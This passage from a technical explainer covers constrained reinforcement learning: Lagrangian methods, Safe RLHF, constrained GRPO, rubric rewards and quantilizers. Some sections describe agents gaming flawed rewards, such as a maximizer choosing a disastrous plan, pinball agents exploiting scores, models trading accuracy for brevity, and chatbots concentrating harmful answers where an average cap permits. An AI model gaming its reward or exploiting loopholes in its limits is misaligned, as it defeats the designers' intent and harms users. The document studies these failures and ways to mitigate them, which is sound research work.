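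Szepesvári concludes that for problems with constraints on expected totals, "combining the rewards alone will be insufficient", and that the reward hypothesis is limiting when a problem has such constraints. This agrees with Bowling and colleagues' earlier argument that a cap on an average breaks the independence axiom. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the conclusion to goals that are convex functions of how often an agent visits each state and action. No reward that stays the same over time can express all of these goals.

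The policy need not randomize much, because with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most $n$ states. Still, Szepesvári admits that randomness can be hard to justify. Customers may object if a website chooses at random what to show them, and an engineer may struggle to explain why a car behaves differently in identical situations. But if randomness is ruled out, even checking whether a feasible policy exists becomes NP-hard.

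Lagrangian training handles the tie by continuing to move the multiplier. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 1, and the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round. Always being fast exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the multiplier rises by that amount each round until it reaches 4.5. The agent then switches to always being slow, which is 0.1 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by that amount each round until it is below 4. From there the agent repeats a cycle of one fast round and nine slow ones. Over each cycle it averages the correct 10% violations and reward of 6.4, although no single round has the right policy.

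### Five rules for a video-game character

Roy and colleagues, most of whom worked at the game company Ubisoft, tested the method on characters that navigate a map. They first measured how hard it is to get the desired behavior with penalties. In their Arena environment, the character had to reach a goal while following the marker and forbidden-terrain rules mentioned earlier, with lava as the forbidden terrain, and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

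With only the marker rule, all seven weights satisfied it, and many produced good navigation. Adding the lava rule required 49 training runs, two of which produced a policy that met both rules and navigated well. With all three rules, none of the 343 runs did. The grid was coarse, so good weights may exist between the tested values, and a better search might find them. But each guess requires a full training run, and each new rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

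They then used constraints, with soft actor-critic (SAC) as the learning algorithm, and raised the number of rules to five:

| Behavior | Highest allowed rate |
|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

When the agent had to follow any one of the five rules alone, it could satisfy that rule and still reach its goal. With all five at once, it satisfied every rule but failed at navigation. It had found a trivial behavior that broke no limits, and it could hardly start moving toward the goal without breaking one. The constraints worked as written, but the designer had left the main task as something to maximize within those limits.

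Part of the trouble came from another feature of the training. If a rule takes a long time to learn, its multiplier can grow so large that it destabilizes everything else. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by ordering an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replacing the order with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the network that estimates future rewards and costs diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed. To prevent this, they made the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to one:

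$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, $a_0$ is a constant, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward. In the fast-and-slow example, a multiplier of 4 becomes a weight of 0.8 on the constraint and 0.2 on the reward. A constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay bounded, and the agent with the impossible order remained stable. The drawback is that constraints take weight away from the reward. If five constraints each had four times the reward's weight, the reward's weight would be 1/21, or about 5%.

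Roy and colleagues fixed this by making success a constraint as well, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Failing at the main task then raised a multiplier, just as walking in lava did. The agent now met all five limits and reached its goal. Early on, though, a success constraint alone gives little guidance to an agent that never reaches the goal, whereas the main reward also increases with each bit of progress toward it. In the final version, which they call a bootstrap constraint, the weight on the main reward is the larger of $\lambda_0$ and the success multiplier. The agent then learned to navigate much faster.

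They also tried the full method in OpenWorld, a much larger map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and pads that throw the character into the air. They kept four of the five rules, dropping the speed limit. The lava limit was stricter, at 0.1%, and the success requirement was lower, at 80%. Training took up to 50 million steps, compared with 10 million for the five-rule Arena task. The agent completed the task within all its limits.

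These results make a good case that thresholds are easier to specify than weights, though the comparison is somewhat uneven. Each run in the penalty search lasted 3 million steps, while the five-rule agents had 10 million, so some of the penalty runs might have improved with more training. The constrained method also needed two fixes before it handled five rules. But those fixes are general, so a designer can reuse them, while penalty weights that work on one map may be useless on the next. In a later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) treats constraints as one tool among several and emphasizes that there is no universal solution.

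Ramirez and colleagues made a more even comparison on a simple classification task, where a model had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalties brought the average to the 70% target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained model at the target was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the model from the nearest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. However, they argue that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size only slows down the solution.

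They would still use penalties for soft preferences. If a designer would accept 11% violations for a large enough gain, a hard cap at 10% doesn't reflect what the designer wants. They also warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

### Removing the reward

A designer might not need a reward, since success can be written as a constraint. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using only constraints. The legs had to end within a thousandth of a radian or meter of their target positions, with the body level. The robot had to have zero probability of falling over or of its body hitting the floor, and its hip joints could not swing faster than 2 radians per second. Without a reward to balance against the constraints, the multipliers only set the constraints'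 relative weights.

The robot learned to stand in simulation and then stood in the real world without further training. Policies trained on five hand-designed rewards all failed to reach the upright pose, but those rewards covered only the pose and falling, so they gave the robot less information than the constraints did. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward could have worked.

### Limits that no policy can meet

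A designer can easily set an impossible constraint without knowing it. If the slow action also caused violations 15% of the time, no policy could stay under 10%, and the multiplier would rise by at least 0.05 every round forever. Ramirez and colleagues suggest using this as a diagnostic, since a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy its constraint. The growth is harder to notice with normalized weights, because none of them can exceed 1.

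Limits of exactly zero cause problems even when a policy can meet them. The measured rate can't be below zero, so the standard update can raise the multiplier but never lower it, and a few early accidents leave the agent permanently overcautious. Many of the theorems exclude such limits by assuming that some policy meets every limit with some margin. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make this assumption in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for example.

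### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the agent is back under the limit, by which time it may be far too high. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrowed a remedy from control engineering. Its update also accounts for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which damps the resulting oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) refines the idea with a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances, and it includes the earlier updates as special cases. Reducing oscillation is still a central aim of *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

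The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. Szepesvári simulated an agent with one state and two actions that had to take the lower-reward action at least half the time. When the multiplier moved faster than the policy, the policy settled on taking that action half the time. When the policy moved faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. Szepesvári remarks that nearly all papers with two update speeds make the policy faster.

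### Guarantees for an average of policies

Even when the multipliers behave well, the standard theorems apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use the mixture, a developer has to store every policy and pick one at random. In the fast-and-slow example, the mixture is within the limit because nine policies in ten are always slow. A developer who picks once and keeps the result has a one in ten chance of deploying an agent that violates the rule every time. Lu and colleagues note that in practice developers deploy the final policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

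Their remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the objective. With its strength set to 10, the objective in the example becomes

$$6 + 4p - \lambda(p - 0.1) - 5(p - 0.1)^2.$$

At $\lambda = 4$, the squared term breaks the tie by making $p = 0.1$ the only maximum. It also means that small errors in the multiplier have little effect. The best policy is fast 11% of the time at 3.9 and 9% of the time at 4.1. With a plain penalty, those figures would be 100% and 0%. Lu and colleagues proved that the final policy approaches the optimum under suitable conditions, and their method did about as well as established ones on simulated robot tasks.

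The same group later took another route in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adding a small bonus for randomness so that each multiplier has a single best policy. The guarantee applies to the final policy, but halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of policy updates by roughly 11.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the cycle part of the agent by including the current multipliers in its state and continuing to update them after training. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three places guarantees this. With their method, an agent facing the fast and slow actions would act fast until the multiplier jumped, then act slowly until it fell again. It would stay at 10% over the long run without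 choosing actions at random. However, the developer has to keep measuring violations for as long as the agent is in use.

Under all of these remedies, the limit still applies to an average, which can hide rare episodes with high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports an example from a simulated driving task. One method, designed to focus on bad outcomes, had an average safety cost of only 1.02 per episode. At least 90% of its episodes had no cost, but the 99th percentile was 39. *Saute RL* instead includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state and imposes a very large penalty for running out. Its average cost was 0.22, and its 99th percentile was zero. In theory, the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces it with a bounded penalty, which makes the method easier to analyze but gives up the aim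 of keeping every run within the limit.

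## Constraints and checklists in training language models

People want a chatbot to be useful but to refuse to help with crimes. In ordinary RLHF, a rater comparing two answers must combine both wishes in a single choice. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, but the reward model learns only which answer the rater chose. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) treats this as a constrained problem, in which training maximizes a reward for helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

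### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues had workers mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

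The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $r(x,y)$ in the usual way. The harm labels train a cost model $c(x,y)$, which should give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Its training compares pairs of answers and also pushes each answer's score toward the correct side of zero.

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would satisfy $c(x,y) \le 0$. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

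$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, while also keeping the model close to its starting point.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Human reviewers judged 53% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In ratings based on human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the harmfulness penalty, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a multiplier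 that changed during training.

The limit applies to the average score, though, not to the share of harmful answers. If nine answers score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is badly harmful. Making harmless answers score lower creates room for more harmful ones. An indicator cost avoids this because every violation counts as 1 and no answer can score below 0.

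### What a limit on an average allows

Even with indicator costs, a cap on the average can allow a serious failure. Suppose a developer caps harmful answers at 1%, and 1% of prompts are about medicine doses. The chatbot can give a harmful answer to every dose question and stay within the cap. Training may encourage this, since it maximizes helpfulness under the cap and so tends to use the permitted violations where they raise the helpfulness score most. If dose questions later grow to 5% of traffic, the violation rate rises to 5% without any change in the chatbot.

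Let $v(x)$ be the probability that the chatbot's answer to prompt $x$ breaks the rule. The table compares a chatbot that breaks the rule on every dose question and nowhere else with one that breaks it 1% of the time on every prompt.

| Constraint | Requirement | Fails on all dose questions | Fails 1% of the time everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Average of $v(x)$ at most 1% | Meets it | Meets it |
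| Per-prompt | $v(x)$ at most 1% for every prompt | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Tail over prompts | Average of $v(x)$ over the worst 1% of prompts at most 5% | Breaks it, at 100% | Meets it, at 1% |

The per-prompt constraint protects each user best, but checking it takes many answers. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate on one prompt is below 1% needs about 300 answers without a violation, or 3 million answers for 10,000 prompts. Users will also write prompts that nobody tested. A separate cap for each topic, with its own multiplier, takes fewer answers to check. These caps would catch the dose problem if the developer had listed medicine doses as a topic.

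A tail constraint can also apply to individual answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD that compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers stay at or below, the new model should have a lower $Q(q)$ than the reference at every $q$. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. It is hard to train for directly, so RAD adds up the improvements and requires a minimum total:

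$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, a high total doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose four equally likely answers from the reference model cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new model's cost 0, 0, 0 and 9. The formula ignores quantiles where the cost rises, so the improvements, weighted by probability, total 1.5. The new model would pass a requirement of 1 even though its worst answer is much worse. RAD can put more weight on high costs. If all the weight were on the worst quarter of answers, the total would be zero and the model would fail. In their experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

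RAD's constraint is useful when some violations are much worse than others, but it can't detect when all the violations fall on one topic. With indicator costs, the two chatbots in the table have the same cost distribution, since 99% of each chatbot's answers have a cost of 0 and 1% have a cost of 1. To tell them apart, a developer has to group answers by prompt or topic before looking at the tail.

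*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator, which predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Each run's risk score is the average probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so long stretches of safe movement don't lower it. The constraint applies to the average score over all runs, which gives no extra weight to the riskiest runs. On the benchmark's first level, the method completed tasks without collisions 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative.

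### Testing and enforcing the limit

Developers can only estimate an average cost from a sample, so a model may seem to meet its limit by luck. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains under a stricter limit than the real one, to make passing more likely. It then calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

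$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs on $n$ test prompts, and $t$ depends on the acceptable risk of error. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the mean is −0.3, the standard deviation is 4, the limit is zero and the acceptable risk is 10%. With 400 test prompts the bound is −0.04 and the model passes, but with 100 it is 0.22 and the model fails.

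In 30 trials at a 10% risk level, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose true average cost was over the limit. If its failure rate were really 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only about 4%. The guarantee applies only to the average cost as scored by the cost model, and only while users keep sending the same mix of prompts.

Other researchers changed how training enforces the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

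$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\, 0\big).$$

The earlier example of a fast action worth 10 and a slow one worth 6 shows why this can work where an ordinary penalty fails. If the agent is fast with probability $p$ and the limit is 10%, the objective is $6 + 4p - \lambda\max(p - 0.1, 0)$. Any $\lambda$ above 4 makes $p = 0.1$ the best choice, whereas an ordinary penalty of $\lambda p$ with the same weight makes the agent always slow. The developer therefore only needs a weight that is large enough. Pandit and colleagues proved a bound on the violation that shrinks as the weight grows, but in practice they chose a moderate weight by experiment. Their constraint also applies to the average across answers. They argue that enforcing it on every answer would make training depend on the worst violation.

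They also criticize how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer can then get a positive cost because the others were even safer. They train their own cost model only on labels of harmful or harmless. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60% of comparisons, but both the penalty and the cost model had changed, so that figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

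The gap between the average of all training policies and the final one also matters for chatbots. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use a two-player problem to show how bad the final policy can be. One player changes $x$ to raise $xy$, the other changes $y$ to lower it, and the solution is where both are zero. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update moves the players about 0.5% further from the solution, so after 100 updates they are about 64% further away than at the start. Li and colleagues' method predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to correct the actual update. They prove that the final policy reaches the optimum if training can choose any probability distribution over answers, but only that it gets near the optimum for a real neural network.

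Developers can also apply a constraint without retraining the model. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed multiplier is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With a KL term, the optimal policy's average cost changes smoothly as $\lambda$ rises. In the fast-and-slow example, suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time and $\beta = 1$. A multiplier of about 6.2 then gives 10% fast actions. Without the KL term, no fixed penalty per violation could single out that rate.

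In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find the multiplier by binary search on a small set of prompts. The unmodified model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This was the best of the inference-time methods they tested and came close to methods that retrain the model. They also use the score to guide the choice of each token (a word or part of a word), but they call the multiplier a heuristic in that case. In both cases, the multiplier may be poorly calibrated if the prompts in use differ from those in the small set.

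### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. If $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Older methods such as PPO usually train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group average for this, which saves memory and computation.

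*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. It uses the same indicator costs, and the same weights that add up to one, as Girgis's earlier work with Roy on video-game characters. The method normalizes the reward and each cost separately before combining them, rather than combining them first and normalizing the total.

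Suppose the reward has weight 0.8 and the constraint has weight 0.2, and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Breaks the rule? | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.16 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | −1.41 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Yes | −0.16 | 0.6 |

The two methods disagree about answers 1 and 4. The costs vary more (standard deviation 0.5) than the rewards (0.1). Girgis and colleagues show that summing first gives each part $k$ an effective weight of $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the part's standard deviation and $\sigma_S$ is the total's. Here the effective weights are 0.62 for the reward and 0.78 for the constraint, so the constraint has more influence despite its smaller multiplier.

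One could defend summing first in this case, because in the original units answer 4 gains 0.16 from its higher reward and loses 0.2 for breaking the rule, so it does score lower than answer 1 under the Lagrangian. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. The stronger objection to summing first is that $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier and changes from group to group. If no answer in a group breaks the rule, only the reward varies, and dividing by $\sigma_S$ cancels the reward's multiplier. Its effective weight is then 1, even if training has reduced the multiplier to 0.01 to enforce the constraint. Normalizing first keeps the weight at 0.01.

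The first test used a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and recharge its battery. It could step on lava or let its battery run low at most 1% of the time. Summing before normalizing pushed both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Normalizing first let the rates rise toward 1%, and the agent learned more consistently across five runs. In a variant with a 10% battery limit, the agent trained by summing first often failed to reach its goal.

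The second test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. The benchmark multiplies a score for progress, comfort and similar measures by four pass-or-fail safety checks, so one failure makes the total zero. Girgis and colleagues constrained three of the checks to pass 99% of the time and maximized the rest. On ordinary scenes, the average score was 0.651 before training, 0.743 after constrained training that summed before normalizing, and 0.774 after constrained training that normalized before summing. The best result with fixed weights was 0.623.

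When they summed first, the car kept leaving the drivable area even after nearly all the weight had moved to the constraint against leaving it, while its progress along the route kept improving for some time. The cancelled multiplier is probably part of the reason, because the reward would keep its full influence whenever the planned paths in a group all stayed on the road or all left it.

In harder scenes, where the car starts out of position, the new method scored 0.516, below the 0.536 of PPO with Lagrange multipliers. It also missed its 99% targets on the ordinary test scenes, where the car stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time and avoided causing a collision 95.7% of the time.

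The third test was on school mathematics problems. The reward favored short solutions, and constraints required correct answers and valid formatting. The models trained with the new method met every limit on the training problems, but on new problems they all fell below the required accuracy:

| Model size (parameters) | Required accuracy | Summed first | Normalized first | PPO with multipliers |
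|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

When they summed first, the largest model learned to write shorter solutions at the expense of accuracy, averaging 120 tokens compared with 257 when they normalized first. PPO was slightly more accurate at this size, but it needed a critic and produced longer solutions.

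Constrained GRPO also gives the model no direct signal to follow a rule on topics where it always breaks that rule. If every answer to a dose question is harmful, the costs within each group are equal, and subtracting their average leaves zero. Multiplying by a larger multiplier still gives zero. The group comparison can reinforce safe answers only if the model sometimes produces them.

### Building a rubric

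A rubric, or checklist, describes an answer in more detail than a single cost does. Each item is a small behavior descriptor, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 items that a judge can check one at a time.
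2. It marks each item as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Pitfalls describe mistakes to avoid, with wording such as "the response avoids misinformation", so that meeting them earns credit.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers, and a second language model judges them against the rubric.
4. GRPO turns the resulting scores into advantages and updates the model.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to score responses with a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checks each item separately and a program calculates the weighted share of items met, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

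The implicit version worked best overall. In one comparison on 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained on a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9%, while one trained with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics written by a language model that had access to the reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as training with human-written rubrics (34.8%). Without the reference answers, model-written rubrics gave only 32.0%, so much of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in those answers. In the main experiments, using a single generic rubric for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt, because the generic rubric missed what each question required.

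Researchers have since applied rubrics more widely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combines rubrics with automatic checks and gets better results than either method alone. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalize faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) train agents using rubrics based on expert feedback.

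### What the sum loses

A weighted sum can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a medical rubric has two Essential items, three Important ones, two Optional ones and one Pitfall, for a total of 5.6 with the weights above. An answer that misses only one Essential item scores 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. An answer that misses only two Important items scores 0.75. Under Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics, missing an Essential item makes an answer invalid, yet here the invalid answer gets the higher reward. Raising the Essential weight to 2 would fix this example, but another answer could still make up for a missing Essential item by meeting enough lesser ones.

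The sum also hides patterns across answers. One chatbot might always leave out the advice to see a doctor, while another misses a different minor item each time. Both could average 0.8, but only the first has a consistent fault that a developer could find and correct. The implicit version hides even more, because nobody knows how much weight the judge gave each item.

One alternative is to give an answer zero whenever it misses an Essential item. The driving benchmark combines its safety checks this way. When Girgis and colleagues used the benchmark's score directly as the reward for GRPO, the trained model scored 0.612, lower than before training. A path that failed one check scored zero no matter how many others it passed, so training could not reward partial improvement.

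A developer could instead cap the share of answers that miss any Essential item, for example at 2%, and maximize the score on the remaining items. The cap works even though every prompt has its own rubric, because any answer can be scored 1 if it misses an Essential item and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the misses from concentrating in one subject, the developer would need a separate cap for each subject and enough prompts in each to measure a 2% rate.

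## Aiming for a target value instead of a maximum

An agent under a cap still maximizes a reward, so a mistake in that reward can still cause bad behavior. A designer can instead require only enough of something, rather than as much as possible. A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected result reaches a threshold. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few percent of a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do. An aspiration set is a range of acceptable averages for one or more measures, and the agent must keep its own averages within that range.

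The delivery robot example shows how these differ. The robot's four routes take 30, 24, 20 and 18 minutes and are 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% footpath. Suppose human couriers choose these routes on 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of their trips.

| Approach | Instruction | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Average 24 minutes or less | Take any of the three quickest routes |
| Quantilizing | Copy a random trip from the quickest 20% of couriers' trips | Go half footpath 75% of the time and mostly footpath 25% |
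| Aspiration set | Average 23 to 25 minutes, with at most 20% footpath | Take the one short cut, perhaps with a few all-road trips |

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people settle for a good enough option. As an instruction to an AI system, satisficing rules out poor results but allows extreme ones. The robot can satisfy "24 minutes or less" by taking the 18-minute route along the footpath, as a maximizer would. A satisficer might even build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this objection while introducing quantilizers, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor had designed partly to avoid it. A quantilizer that draws on human behavior will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if people rarely do.

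### How a quantilizer limits hidden costs

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, and sort the actions by their expected utility $U(a)$, the score the designer wrote down. In the definition that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes from Taylor, a $q$-quantilizer picks each action with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{if it is below.} \end{cases}$$

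An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. For any action, $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, so the quantilizer's probability of taking it is at most $1/q$ times its probability under the base distribution.

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the designer forgot to include in $U$. The quantilizer's expected cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[c(a)].$$

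If $q = 0.1$ and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01. For example, suppose people choose each of 1,000 plans equally often, and one plan causes a disaster with a cost of 1. If that plan also has the highest utility, a maximizer always picks it, for an expected cost of 1, while the 0.1-quantilizer picks it 1% of the time. The designer doesn't need to know which plan is dangerous for this bound to hold.

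The KL penalty used in RLHF also keeps an agent near a base distribution, but it does not cap each action's probability separately. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.30, from its base. An agent limited only by a maximum divergence of 2.30 could pick the disastrous plan 43% of the time.

Making a quantilizer safer reduces its performance. If people find a good solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around one in a million to find it reliably, and hidden costs could then grow a millionfold without violating the bound. Repeated decisions also loosen the bound. If the agent quantilizes three successive steps separately with $q = 0.1$, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^3$ times as likely, and an expected cost of 0.001 could rise to 1. The bound stays at a factor of 10 only if the agent chooses the whole plan in a single draw.

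The bound also depends on the hidden effects being costs. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden cost of 1. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a 0.5-quantilizer could choose only from the half with hidden costs. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover hidden benefits up to a known size, with a correction that grows as $q$ shrinks. When hidden benefits have a limit, Taylor's results show that some quantilizer gives the best guarantee available to a designer who knows only the average hidden effect of the base actions. If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden costs do, either copying the base distribution or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

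### Choosing the base distribution

Quantilization depends on the base distribution having a low expected cost. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect this of human demonstrations. Teachers may forget to include some failures in the reward, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they leave out should be rare in their demonstrations. This argument is more convincing for ordinary tasks than for new ones, where nobody has demonstrated careful behavior.

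In practice a developer would probably have to learn the base distribution from examples, which creates another gap. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a model trained to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The agent can then choose such actions while staying close to the imitator. More training data helps only very slowly, because new simple situations keep arising. When they trained an agent with a penalty for straying from the language model Mixtral-8x7B, the agent exploited the probability that the model still gave to simple behavior. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

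A quantilizer has the same weakness, though the $1/q$ factor limits the damage. If people would never choose a disastrous plan but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose it 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggested an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but had no practical version to test.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The first rewarded a car in a valley for moving right, although the goal was to reach the finish quickly. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to move forward without falling. The third rewarded a pinball player with the game's score, although the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The base distributions came from human play, with 901 recorded runs for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and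 380 for pinball.

The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a flawed reward, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitating people. In all three tasks, the agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it and did badly by the true measure. The quantilizers did better, but plain imitation roughly matched or beat them in most comparisons. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. In the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a small sample of human play, and smaller values of $q$ left them with fewer runs to copy.

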